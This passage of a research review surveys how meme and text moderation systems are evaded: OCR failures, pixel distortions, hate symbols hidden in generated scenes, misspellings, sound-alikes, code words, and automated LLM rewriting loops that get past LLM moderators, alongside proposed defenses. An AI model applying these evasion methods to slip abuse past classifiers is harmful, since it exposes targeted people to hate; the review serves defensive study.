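*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested how well software reads the text in memes when nobody is trying to fool it. The researchers collected 2,840 memes from the image-sharing site Pinterest and ran three text-reading (OCR) programs on 100 of them and on 100 from Facebook's Hateful Memes data. They scored how closely the output matched a person's transcription, with 1 as the best possible score. The combination of program and image preparation that worked best on Facebook's memes scored 0.70, and a different combination worked best on Pinterest's, scoring 0.67. Each did about half as well on the other set, scoring 0.36 and 0.32.

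The researchers then took models trained on the clean captions supplied with Facebook's data and tested them with OCR output instead. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall for the hateful memes. A text-only model's score fell by about a fifth, from 0.408 to 0.320. The best model that used both the picture and the supplied text fell only from 0.499 to 0.471. Two CLIP models that used only the picture were unaffected, and their scores of 0.509 and 0.556 were higher than the others' even with clean captions.

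On the Pinterest memes, the CLIP models scored slightly higher still, while the best model that relied on OCR dropped to 0.377. Some of that drop may have other causes. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were plain text and 7% were screenshots, both rare in Facebook's data. The labels were also rough, because Kirk and colleagues counted a meme as hateful if it came from a search for terms such as "offensive memes". The comparison on Facebook's own memes is cleaner, since only the source of the caption changed.

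Some people have tried to cause such errors on purpose. In September 2018, Facebook described Rosetta, a tool that extracted words from about a billion public images and videos a day and passed them to a neural network for analysis. After the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory linked to news articles about Rosetta, followers made memes with obscured fonts, distorted text or backwards writing, as WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI* reported that month. It was unclear whether any of these memes got past Rosetta, or whether their makers had seriously tested them. The case is evidence that people will attack OCR once they know a platform depends on it, but it provides no success rate.

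WIRED also describes a more definite failure. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that changing certain properties of a photo could stop the Chinese social network WeChat from detecting text in it, which left the software with no words to check. The usual fix is to add the missed examples to the training data and retrain the model. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the magazine that this could take anywhere from a few minutes to a few weeks and would probably start an arms race.

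Vision-language models can read a caption from the picture without separate OCR software, but they still have trouble with awkward lettering. For *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues assembled 1,700 images containing harmful text, 1,100 of them from the web. They kept an image only if at least two of three annotators agreed on its text. They then asked each model to write down the text and judge whether the image was safe.

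Six of the nine types of alteration made the text hard to read, for example by making it faint, covering part of it or using an unusual style. Averaged over these six types, OpenAI's GPT-5 recovered the harmful text from 9.9% of the images and passed 98.5% as safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered it from 22.6% and passed 84.9%. Asking the largest of the open Qwen models to reason step by step helped only a little, reducing the share it passed from 90.4% to 82.7%.

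Poor reading cannot explain all of these failures. The other three types of alteration left the text legible but disguised its meaning. GPT-5 recovered the text from 45.1% of those images but passed 98.7% of the full set, so it passed nearly every text it had read. It might have passed many of the same texts in plain type. The strict definition of evasion counts only texts that a model would otherwise have flagged, and Li and colleagues do not separate those in their main results.

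### Scoring a distorted meme

Even if the caption stays legible, a change to the whole picture can mislead the classifier. Evtimov and colleagues simulated skilled attackers who calculated small pixel changes to mislead a particular model or component. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested nine cruder distortions that someone could apply with ordinary image-editing software and no knowledge of the model. Three changed the lettering by adding a small friendly word, blurring the text, or speckling it with black and white dots. Five changed the whole picture with light or heavy speckling, a newsprint texture, or slight or strong scattering of the pixels. The ninth combined the friendly word with speckling.

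The researchers applied each distortion to test memes from the Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI collections. MAMI contains misogynistic and harmless memes about women. They ran OCR on the distorted pictures so that OCR errors could affect the result, as they would on a platform. Two of the three classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, combined words and image regions early in processing. The third processed the text and the picture separately and combined the results near the end.

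| Collection | Average loss in macro-F1 for the three models | Largest single loss | Effect of the combined repair on UNITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.8–2.2% | 6.7% | 2.5% better |
| MAMI | 3.0–6.0% | 16.5% | 2.3% worse |
| HarMeme | 7.4–9.9% | 28.2% | 0.9% better |

Changing the picture lowered scores much more than changing the lettering. Averaged over all models and collections, the five picture distortions reduced macro-F1 by about 7% and the three text distortions by about 1%. Adding the friendly word raised the average score slightly. Strong pixel scattering caused the largest loss, reducing every model's score on HarMeme by at least 25%. The paper's abstract mentions a drop "as high as 10%", which fits the largest average drop but understates the largest single drop.

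The researchers distorted the harmless memes too, and macro-F1 also falls when a model starts flagging those, so these losses are not evasion rates. The researchers did not measure whether people could still read the distorted memes. The small losses on Hateful Memes are less reassuring than they look, because the models scored only 61–64 on the undistorted versions and had little accuracy to lose.

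Aggarwal and colleagues then tried two repairs on UNITER, the best classifier on two of the three collections. The first, contrastive learning, trained the model to represent each meme and an altered copy similarly, and different memes differently. The alterations included blur, different colours and typing errors. The second, adversarial training, added small disturbances to the model's internal representations of words and image regions during training. The researchers also combined the repairs by averaging the predictions of the two resulting models.

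The combined repair improved results on two of the three collections. On Hateful Memes, it raised the score by more than the distortions had lowered it, so part of the gain was probably a general improvement in the model. On HarMeme, where the distortions did the most harm, it recovered less than a tenth of the average loss. It made results on MAMI worse, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of that collection's original images. Contrastive learning alone lowered the average score on all three collections. Neither repair solved the newsprint texture or the combined distortion. The results cover only distorted memes, so a platform would still have to check how the repairs affect ordinary ones.

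The models are also old. In their 2025 work on fine-tuning, Mei and colleagues describe how researchers moved from models like UNITER to CLIP and then to large vision-language models. The newer models' higher scores were measured on undistorted memes. Better accuracy on these may bring some resistance to speckles and newsprint, since larger models have trained on more varied images, but it has not brought much resistance to pictures that contain a second picture.

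### Messages hidden in a scene

Image generators can now make a realistic scene whose light and dark areas form a word or symbol. Up close, a viewer sees a forest or a crowded street, and the word or symbol appears when they step back or squint. Each picture is new, so it matches nothing in a hash bank, and it contains no ordinary lettering for OCR to find.

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderation models detect hateful messages in such pictures. They combined 62 messages (23 slurs and 39 images of hate symbols) with 30 descriptions of harmless scenes to produce 1,860 pictures. Three annotators judged whether each message was complete and recognisable, and 1,571 pictures qualified. The generator's built-in safety checker, which the researchers had turned off, would have blocked only 3% of the 1,860.

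In 540 of the 1,571 pictures, annotators noticed the message only in a blurred or shrunken version. For pictures with slurs, the share was 59%, even though the annotators knew what they were looking for. A fainter message is therefore also harder for people to find, including the poster's intended audience. The other 1,031 pictures are better examples of evasion, because annotators recognised those messages immediately.

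The researchers ran six classifiers, four of them commercial, and nine vision-language models on the pictures. They also tested the same 62 messages in plain view. This table gives the share that some of the models flagged.

| Model | Slurs in plain view | Symbols in plain view | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open classifier) | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
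| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Q16 was the best of the six classifiers. Among the vision-language models, LLaVA-Next, an open model, had the highest scores, flagging 10.2% of the hidden slurs and 9.0% of the hidden symbols when a prompt guided it through the picture step by step. With simpler prompts, it had flagged only 8.7% of the slurs shown in plain view, so it may not have recognised many of the hidden slurs it flagged.

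The first two columns affect how to interpret the low scores. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only one of the 23 slurs and one of the 39 symbols in plain view, so hiding them could hardly make it do worse. GPT-4o flagged all 62 in plain view but very few of the hidden ones, which is strong evidence that hiding the message caused the failure. The test contained only hateful pictures, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and a high score alone would not prove that a model was useful.

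The vision-language models mostly failed to detect the shape, so they could not judge it. When Qu and colleagues hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked what was there, the best model identified 9.5% of the digits. The researchers trace the problem to the part of the model that converts an image into numbers, which in all the open models they tested was a vision transformer, usually from CLIP. Its outputs grouped the pictures by scene, regardless of the hidden message. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and captions usually describe the obvious objects. It also processes each picture in one fixed way, whereas a person who suspects something can look again from farther away.

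*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by filtering out a picture's fine detail, such as leaves or brickwork. Fine detail consists of rapid changes in brightness across the picture, while the hidden message consists of slow ones. As the researchers removed more of the detail, the share of CLIP's attention on the hidden characters rose from 59.6% to 73.7%. Shrinking the filtered picture as well raised it to 88.3%. The texture had been drawing the model's attention away from the characters.

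Tu and colleagues also tested newer models on harmless letters, digits and Chinese characters hidden in generated scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5.2%. Ten human participants averaged 99.0%. The same models read 87–95% of the characters on a plain white background. These companies have since released stronger models, which may do better, but the general improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had done little to fix this weakness.

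The obvious fix is to filter the picture before a model judges it. Qu and colleagues found that blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. *SemVink* (2025) reports an even larger effect from shrinking the picture, which raised models' recognition of hidden words and objects from at most 5.36% to at least 91%. However, the right amount of filtering depends on the size of the hidden shape, and too much destroys a small one.

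Tu and colleagues therefore gave each model the original picture with three filtered versions of different strengths. Accuracy rose to 50.2% for GPT-5.2, 41.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a big improvement but still far below the human result. In tests on one of the Qwen models, the extra pictures increased processing time by about a third and barely affected its answers to ordinary questions about images. Without the original picture, accuracy on one set of those questions fell from 47.5% to 5.0%. A platform would therefore have to pay to check the filtered versions as well as the original.

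High detection rates can also hide many false alarms. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, measured balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on hateful and harmless pictures, so flagging everything scores only 50%. They found that simple rules based on any single filter reached about 60% at most on pictures from Qu and colleagues' dataset, including those with hidden digits. The filters made hidden hate easier to detect but also led to more false alarms.

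Their own system does much better, with a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It makes seven versions of each picture, learns how much weight to give each one, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols prepared in the same way. It still flagged about 9% of the harmless pictures, all of which contained hidden digits. Most of the hateful pictures it missed contained faint symbols. The test does not show how often the system would flag ordinary pictures, which are so common on a platform that even a small error rate would matter.

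Another method tries to recover the hidden shape itself. A generator makes these pictures by following a guide image that contains only the shape. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, trained a small network to reconstruct that guide from the finished scene, then asked a vision-language model what the reconstruction showed. On 3,000 pictures with hidden shapes, the model identified 60.2%, compared with 6.3% when given the scenes directly and 33.3% with the researchers' version of the multiple-filter method. The added step took 7.4 milliseconds. The gain was largest for faint shapes, where filters perform worst. For hidden words, reconstruction and filtering performed about equally well.

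But the network was trained on pictures made in only one way. On pictures from one other generating setup, its accuracy fell to 4.8%, compared with 22.6% for the multiple-filter method. A platform could retrain the network for each new generator but, as with banked copies of a video, it would first need to notice that people were using that generator.

The library in Chen and Soydaner's system has a similar limit. The system is not designed to discover hateful terms that nobody has listed, and it performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of symbol. Moderators can add a new slur or symbol without retraining the whole system, and a reviewer can check which entry a picture supposedly matched. The researchers recommend human oversight because false alarms and new forms of evasion remain possible. Even if the system recovered a hidden word perfectly, it would still have to judge the text, which people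 can also disguise.

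## Changing the words

If a forum bans praise of pears, a member who wants to post "pears are delicious" can change the sentence at three levels. Misspelling gives "paers are delicious". Substitution replaces the banned word with a sound-alike ("pairs are delicious") or a code word that members already know ("lamps are delicious"). Rewriting makes the same point in a new sentence, perhaps by recommending the green fruit with the narrow top.

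Most research on these changes uses plain text rather than memes, so the results apply to captions that software has already read correctly. The picture can make a disguised word easier to understand. A photograph of an orchard would help people work out what "lamps" means, and might help a model too.

### Misspelled words

A person can recognize "paers" as "pears" with two letters swapped. Older classifiers kept a list of known words and replaced everything else with a single marker for unknown words, so they treated "paers" the same as random typing. Most current language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Pears" may be a single piece that the model has learned to associate with fruit, while "paers" may be split into "pa" and "ers", which appear mostly in unrelated words in the model's training data. According to *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019),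 the underlying problem is that a small change in the letters can cause a large and unpredictable change in the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early test, which involved Perspective, Google's service for scoring how toxic a comment is. In February 2017, shortly after Perspective launched, the researchers took nine insulting sentences from its demonstration page, where the sentences scored between 79% and 91%. Misspelling the offensive words or breaking them up with punctuation or spaces lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. A change that worked in one sentence was also likely to work in others, so an evader could reuse it.

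Hosseini and colleagues chose the nine sentences and the changes by hand, so the test does not show how often misspelling would have worked in general. When they added "not" to the original sentences, which turned most of the insults into denials, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective seemed to rely on the offensive words themselves, which would explain why it both missed disguised insults and flagged harmless sentences.

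Google improved the service quickly. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, made the same changes to the same nine sentences and got scores between 38% and 94%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) states that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 test, but that paper is about negated sentences, and the 2018 scores contradict it on misspelling. Even after the improvement, Gröndahl and colleagues brought all nine scores below 40%, the range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic, by combining altered word boundaries with one irrelevant friendly word.

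They also tested seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. Some analyzed whole words and others analyzed short runs of characters. This table gives the F1 scores of one detector of each kind on the hateful texts. The detectors used different test data, so the useful comparison is within each column.

| Test texts | Character-based detector | Word-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.75 | 0.76 |
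| Letters swapped within words | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Letters swapped, then spell-checked | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Letters swapped, detector retrained on similar errors | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Spaces removed, detector retrained on similar texts | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Swapping two letters leaves many of the short runs of characters in a sentence intact, so the character-based detector can still use them. Removing the spaces turns the whole sentence into one unknown word for the word-based detector. Retraining cannot fix that, because the detector would recognise a sentence without spaces only if exactly the same one had been in its training data.

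Spell-checking is a simple form of text normalisation, which restores altered words to their standard form before a classifier scores them. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) placed a more specialised filter of this kind in front of Perspective. Normalisation can reverse predictable changes, such as always using the same digit for the same letter, but handles inventive ones less well. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) points out that even a leading spelling corrector relied on a fixed list of common errors or on errors generated by randomly shuffling characters, neither of which covers all the changes people make on purpose.

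Normalisation can also change words that were not disguised. "Duck" can be a disguised swear word or a bird, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. The 2019 work on robust classification therefore used a model trained to restore each word from its context. Hosseini and colleagues had already warned that a plain spell-checker might increase false alarms.

Google's researchers later removed the fixed vocabulary. The model in Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), *A New Generation of Perspective API*, reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. To test it, the researchers replaced a growing share of the letters in English comments with similar-looking characters. Every model became less accurate as the share rose, but the new one was always the most accurate.

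The new model regained its full accuracy after further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered. It then had an 86% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. But the researchers had written the list of alterations themselves, so this result shows that a model can learn known alterations, not that it can handle new ones. Google first introduced the model only for ten new languages, not including English.

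General language models can now handle many misspellings without these repairs. For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), Fillies, Robertson and Hancock wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. They disguised one to five words in each, using seven methods, and asked seven models whether the results contained misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words were misspelled. Misspellings can still get past dedicated classifiers, as they did with OpenAI's moderation service in the *HateBench* replication.

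### Sound-alikes and code words

Substitution avoids the weakness of misspelling, which is that the altered word looks wrong. "Pairs", used in place of "pears", is an ordinary word, so a spell-checker won't correct it, and a model that takes it literally interprets the sentence as being about pairs. To detect the substitution, the model has to identify the literal meaning as odd and then find a word that sounds the same. A code word such as "lamps" is even harder to detect because neither its spelling nor its sound resembles "pears".

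Sound-alikes are easy to find in Chinese because many characters share a pronunciation. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) attributes their use to intensive censorship based on word lists. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists used them to discuss censored subjects on the social network Weibo. People who post abuse have adopted a technique that others developed to evade state censorship.

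English speakers call similar practices "algospeak", especially on the video platform TikTok. Many people who use it are not abusive. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), some users disguise words such as "lesbian" and "dead" because they fear the platform will remove or suppress their videos. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who mostly tried to predict how the software would read their videos. They wanted to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while still reaching their intended viewers. Steen and colleagues report complaints that moderation ignored context, seemed random, made mistakes and was biased against marginalised communities.

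The nineteen interviews show that people disguise words for reasons other than abuse, so a disguised word is weak evidence that a post breaks the rules. The interviews cannot establish how often TikTok removed acceptable videos. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) found altered words most often on subjects such as race, gender and sexuality, but also in videos at little risk of removal, where people used them to be creative or to signal their politics. If most people who disguise words are not abusive, a platform that penalised disguised words in general would mostly hurt non-abusive users, many of whom already expect unfair treatment.

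Platforms can add a popular disguise to their lists, but its users then switch to another. Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who interviewed the creators, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon notices a new spelling, and people turn to new codes, images or gestures.

Each switch has a price, because the audience has to learn the new code. Fillies and colleagues express this as a trade-off. If *U* is the share of readers who understand a disguised message and *D* is the chance that the detector flags it, an evader wants to make

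*U* × (1 − *D*)

as large as possible. Suppose that 90% of readers understand a light disguise and the detector flags it 80% of the time. The result is 0.18. A moderate disguise that 60% understand and the detector flags 30% of the time gives 0.42. A heavy disguise that only 20% understand gives 0.19 even if the detector flags it just 5% of the time. In this invented case, the moderate disguise reaches the most people.

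In the COVID-19 experiment, code words were the most effective disguise. The researchers estimated that replacing between two and four words was enough to get half of the statements past each of the seven models. But code words were also the hardest to decode. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word only about 40% of the time after a single replacement, though it recovered most misspelled words.

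The experiment measured understanding with models rather than human readers, which matters most for code words. People who have called pears "lamps" for months would understand the sentence at once, but a stranger would not. A code is therefore more useful for abuse within a group than for reaching the public.

Tests on real posts give a better idea of how well models recognise sound-alikes. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote in which people had replaced words with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. Half were offensive, and the others were typing errors or harmless wordplay. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments but wrongly flagged only 6 of the harmless ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed 114 and wrongly flagged 19.

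Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its misses from 141 to 157. In one example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o checked the sentence for offensive sound-alikes, found none, and judged the literal meaning harmless. Supplying the pronunciation alongside the comment helped a little, reducing misses from 141 to 125 but raising wrong flags from 6 to 9.

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses pronunciation to restore disguised words. It compares every stretch of a Chinese sentence with a list of offensive words and marks any stretch that sounds the same as a listed word or nearly the same, allowing for common regional accents. On the imaginary forum, this step would mark "pairs" in both "pairs are delicious" and "pairs of socks". A language model then estimates how probable the sentence is with each word, and the software makes the replacement only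 if the listed word makes the sentence more probable. It would change "pairs are delicious" to "pears are delicious", which is more probable, but leave "pairs of socks" unchanged because "pears of socks" is much less probable.

The second step, filtering the matches with a language model, was essential. On one collection of disguised texts, sound matching alone found 93% of the disguised characters, but only 11% of the characters it marked were disguised. For example, it wrongly marked the ordinary word for "clean", which sounds similar to a slang word for an argumentative person. After filtering, 91% of the matches were correct, but the system found only 69% of the disguised characters. On a second collection, the full system found 88% of the disguised characters, and nearly all its matches were correct.

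The method can restore only words already on the list, so it cannot discover a new code. It also does not cover emoji or characters that people have split into parts. Ma and colleagues want a person to check everything the method flags.

How often each kind of change causes a classifier to make errors depends on the language and the model. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports on a classifier trained on disguised Korean text. It misclassified 27% of texts whose altered words kept their pronunciation, 35% of those with disrupted spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with added symbols and emoji. Added symbols and emoji were a bigger problem for this classifier than sound-alikes, so a platform cannot assume that fixes developed for English or Chinese will address the main weakness in other languages.

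### Rewriting in response to moderation

An evader can express the same intent in a new sentence that contains no banned or altered word. Sound matching and spell-checking cannot catch this, so the model has to detect the intent from the whole sentence. If it succeeds, the evader can try another sentence. A fixed test set cannot measure how well a detector withstands repeated rewording, because its examples do not change when the detector catches them.

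*EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026 by researchers mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, measures this kind of evasion directly. Jian and colleagues began with 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The texts cover advertising, gambling and fraud, pornography, spam, and abuse, with about 1,000 of each. Professional moderators recorded what each text really meant. The researchers then sorted the texts into 229 groups of up to 25 similar messages with similar disguises.

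In each of twelve rounds, one model rewrites all the texts in a group using a shared approach, and the moderator under test decides which rewrites to block. A second model compares each rewrite with the original and scores from 0 to 1 how recognisable the harmful intent still is. A third model analyses the failures and proposes a new approach, which the system adopts only if it improves the group's score. The rewrites can alter spelling, substitute words or change whole sentences, so the results do not separate the effect of changing whole sentences from that of the simpler changes.

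For a group of *n* texts, the score is

(b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ) / n,

where *b* is 1 if a rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and *c* is its recognisability. Suppose that a group has four texts. The moderator blocks one rewrite and passes three, with recognisability scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The group's score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.4. The published attack success rate is simpler: it counts a rewrite as a success if it passes and scores at least 0.5 for recognisability. Here that makes two successes out of four, or 50%.

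Jian and colleagues tested thirteen moderators: seven leading models, three small open models, and a version of each small model with extra training. The table shows the results for the leading models. The first column of figures gives the share of texts that each model allowed before any rewriting. The others give attack success rates after twelve rounds.

| Moderator | All texts, before rewriting | All texts, after twelve rounds | Abusive texts, after twelve rounds |
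|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Before rewriting, the leading models caught about 62% of texts that had got past the platforms' own moderation. The test contained no acceptable texts, so it does not show how many of those the models would have flagged. Rewriting the abusive texts more than doubled the share they missed. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, which suggests that an evader would not need many attempts to benefit.

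For abusive memes, the 62.5% average is more relevant than the 80.3%, because four-fifths of the texts were not abuse. Results varied widely between models, from less than half for GPT-5.5 to more than three-quarters for GLM 5.1. The small models did much worse, averaging 95.3% on abusive texts, which is a problem for any platform that uses them to save money.

The success rates depend on a model that labelled whether a message was still recognisable. To check its labels, people examined 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They agreed with 228 of the 272 that the model had labelled recognisable, a precision of 83.8%, but they also recognised the harmful intent in 128 of the 166 that it had labelled unrecognisable. Labelling every rewrite recognisable would have been right 81.3% of the time, so the model added little.

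Jian and colleagues conclude that the published rates are a conservative lower bound, but the human checks do not quite support this. If 83.8% of the counted successes were recognisable, the 80.3% average would fall to about 67%. Adding recognisable rewrites that the model had wrongly rejected could raise it to about 83% at most. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but most attacks on the leading models would still succeed anywhere in that range. It is also uncertain whether ordinary readers would recognise the rewrites, because the model judged each one beside the original, and readers on a platform would see only the rewrite.

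The simulated evader also had advantages that a real one would lack. It received the moderator's reasons for each decision, which a platform may withhold. Twelve rounds with a group of 25 texts can take about 300 submissions, enough to get a person's account suspended. Success also depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% when a different open model did the rewriting, and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused or otherwise failed to cooperate with most requests. Safeguards on general models can therefore make this kind of evasion harder, at least until evaders find a capable model without them.

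An evader could also make fewer submissions to the target moderator by practising on a different one. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three leading models and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. These rates are similar to the best results from copying a detector in *HateBench*, but this method doesn't require a copy.

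The results may not carry over to other languages, since the texts and their disguises come from Chinese platforms. The companies behind several of the leading models have since released stronger ones, which may recognise more of the rewrites, but evaders now have better models for rewriting too.

Training the moderator on a platform's own data is a natural defence, but it made little difference when Jian and colleagues tested it. They gave the three small models extra training on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled, half of them harmful. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B and rose slightly against the other two models, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%.

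Google's byte-reading model recovered fully, but it was tested on the same kinds of alteration that it had trained on, whereas the small models faced software that kept changing its approach until something worked. Extra training can teach a model the disguises that people have already used, which is worthwhile because many evaders copy each other. To keep up with evaders who adapt, a platform would have to keep collecting texts that get past its current model, for example by having people write them, and retrain each time. *EvoHarmBench* did not test how much that would help.

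## Abuse that depends on context

An abusive meme can have a legible caption, ordinary words and an unedited photograph, with an insult that depends on something the viewer already knows. To understand the skunk meme, people only need to know that skunks smell. Lin and colleagues discuss a harder case from GOAT-Bench, a picture of Adolf Hitler going through papers with a caption complaining about the gas bill. The joke is about the gas chambers, which the meme doesn't mention.

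Some memes rely on knowledge that far fewer people share. Sharma, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes*, describe a punctuation meme that users of the forum 4chan spread to promote hostility towards Jews. To anyone who doesn't know the code, it looks like a typing quirk. The paper also mentions Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that appears in both harmless and racist memes. An ironic caption means the opposite of its literal words, and a joke about last week's news may make no sense to anyone who missed the story.

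It is hard to tell whether a meme like this is evasion in the strict sense, because its maker may never have tried a plainer version. A direct test would pair each implied insult with an explicit one. GOAT-Bench and similar collections contain no such pairs, so they measure how well models understand implied abuse, regardless of why the poster implied it.

### Why cleaning the input does not help

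GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023, classified the gas bill meme as harmless. Lin and colleagues supplied the caption as text, so poor OCR did not cause the error. The model's explanation described someone reviewing documents in a historical setting and called the caption a common complaint about the cost of living. It did not mention Hitler, so the model may have failed to recognise him or avoided naming him.

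Pictures with a slur hidden in the scenery cause a different kind of failure. GPT-4o missed nearly all of these hidden messages but caught most of them once filtering had made them visible, so the problem was perception. Spell-checkers and better OCR also recover a message in the input that the model cannot read. With the gas bill meme, the model already has a clear picture and the exact caption, so cleaning them up would not help.

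A model may lack a fact about the world, such as how the Nazis murdered Jews, which it can learn in training or look up. But it may also lack a fact about the post, such as who wrote it, who the audience was or what it replied to. Suppose ten people post an identical sentence containing a slur. Six belong to the group the slur targets and are joking with friends, and four are attacking strangers. A detector that receives only the sentence has to treat all ten posts alike, so it gets at least four wrong. In general, if a share *q* of identical posts is abusive, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Even a much more capable model cannot do better unless the platform gives it more information about each post.

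### GOAT-Bench and its scores

GOAT-Bench draws on six earlier collections for its five yes-or-no tasks. The hatefulness memes come from Facebook's Hateful Memes data, the misogyny memes from MAMI, and the offensiveness memes from a collection about the 2016 US presidential election. The harmfulness task uses memes about COVID-19 and US politics. The sarcasm task uses posts from Twitter and makes up more than a quarter of the benchmark, although sarcasm is often harmless. One linguist rechecked the original labels, and Lin and colleagues kept only the memes whose labels the linguist agreed with, which probably removed many of the most debatable cases.

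GPT-4V had the highest average macro-F1 in the original study, 70.29%. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4V scored 71.23%, and GPT-4o later scored 71.04%. Adding labelled examples to the prompt often lowered scores. With six examples, the score of the open model LLaVA fell from 61.14% to 40.45%.

Lin and colleagues tested other languages on separate collections of memes. GPT-4V scored 68.1% on Chinese memes, 44.3% on Tamil memes and 33.8% on memes that mix Hindi and English. Its accuracy on the Hindi-English memes was 51.0%. A model that gave the same answer to every meme in a balanced test would get almost exactly the same score and accuracy as GPT-4V did on the Hindi-English memes, so GPT-4V may have extracted nothing useful from them.

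A correct label does not prove that a model understood the meme. In one misogynistic example, a gun captioned "respect" threatens women lying on the ground. GPT-4V gave the right label but explained that the person in the picture was ignoring respect in favour of women. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also describes correct labels with flawed reasoning in a study of four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. A model that reaches the right label through flawed reasoning may well miss the same joke in another picture.

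These scores are now mostly out of date. In *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's average to 74.67% by warning it about likely mistakes. They had GPT-4o write a note on each meme in a labelled library, explaining why a model might miss the abuse or see abuse that wasn't there. For each new meme, their system found library memes with a similar target and technique and added their notes to the prompt. In this table of macro-F1 scores, the first two columns of results come from Lin and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

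| Task | Memes | GPT-4V | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o without notes | GPT-4o with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 2,000 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Misogyny | 1,000 | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Offensiveness | 743 | 61.3% | 61.2% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| Sarcasm | 1,820 | 75.1% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 82.4% |
| Harmfulness | 1,063 | 63.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Average | 6,626 in total | 70.3% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 74.7% |

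The notes seem to have helped most with sarcasm, but Lin and colleagues had already got 78.7% from the same version of GPT-4o with a different prompt. On the other four tasks, the notes added about 2.5 percentage points on average. For another model, InternVL3-14B, the full method raised the average from 59.4% to 70.9%. Drawing candidates from the library at random still raised it to 66.9%, about two-thirds of the full gain, so relevance mattered less than one might expect.

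Newer general models are not clearly better without help. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time on the HarMeme test of COVID-19 memes. On the same test, *Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports 69.5% for GPT-5.5 and 68.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released stronger models.

### Filters that react to half a meme

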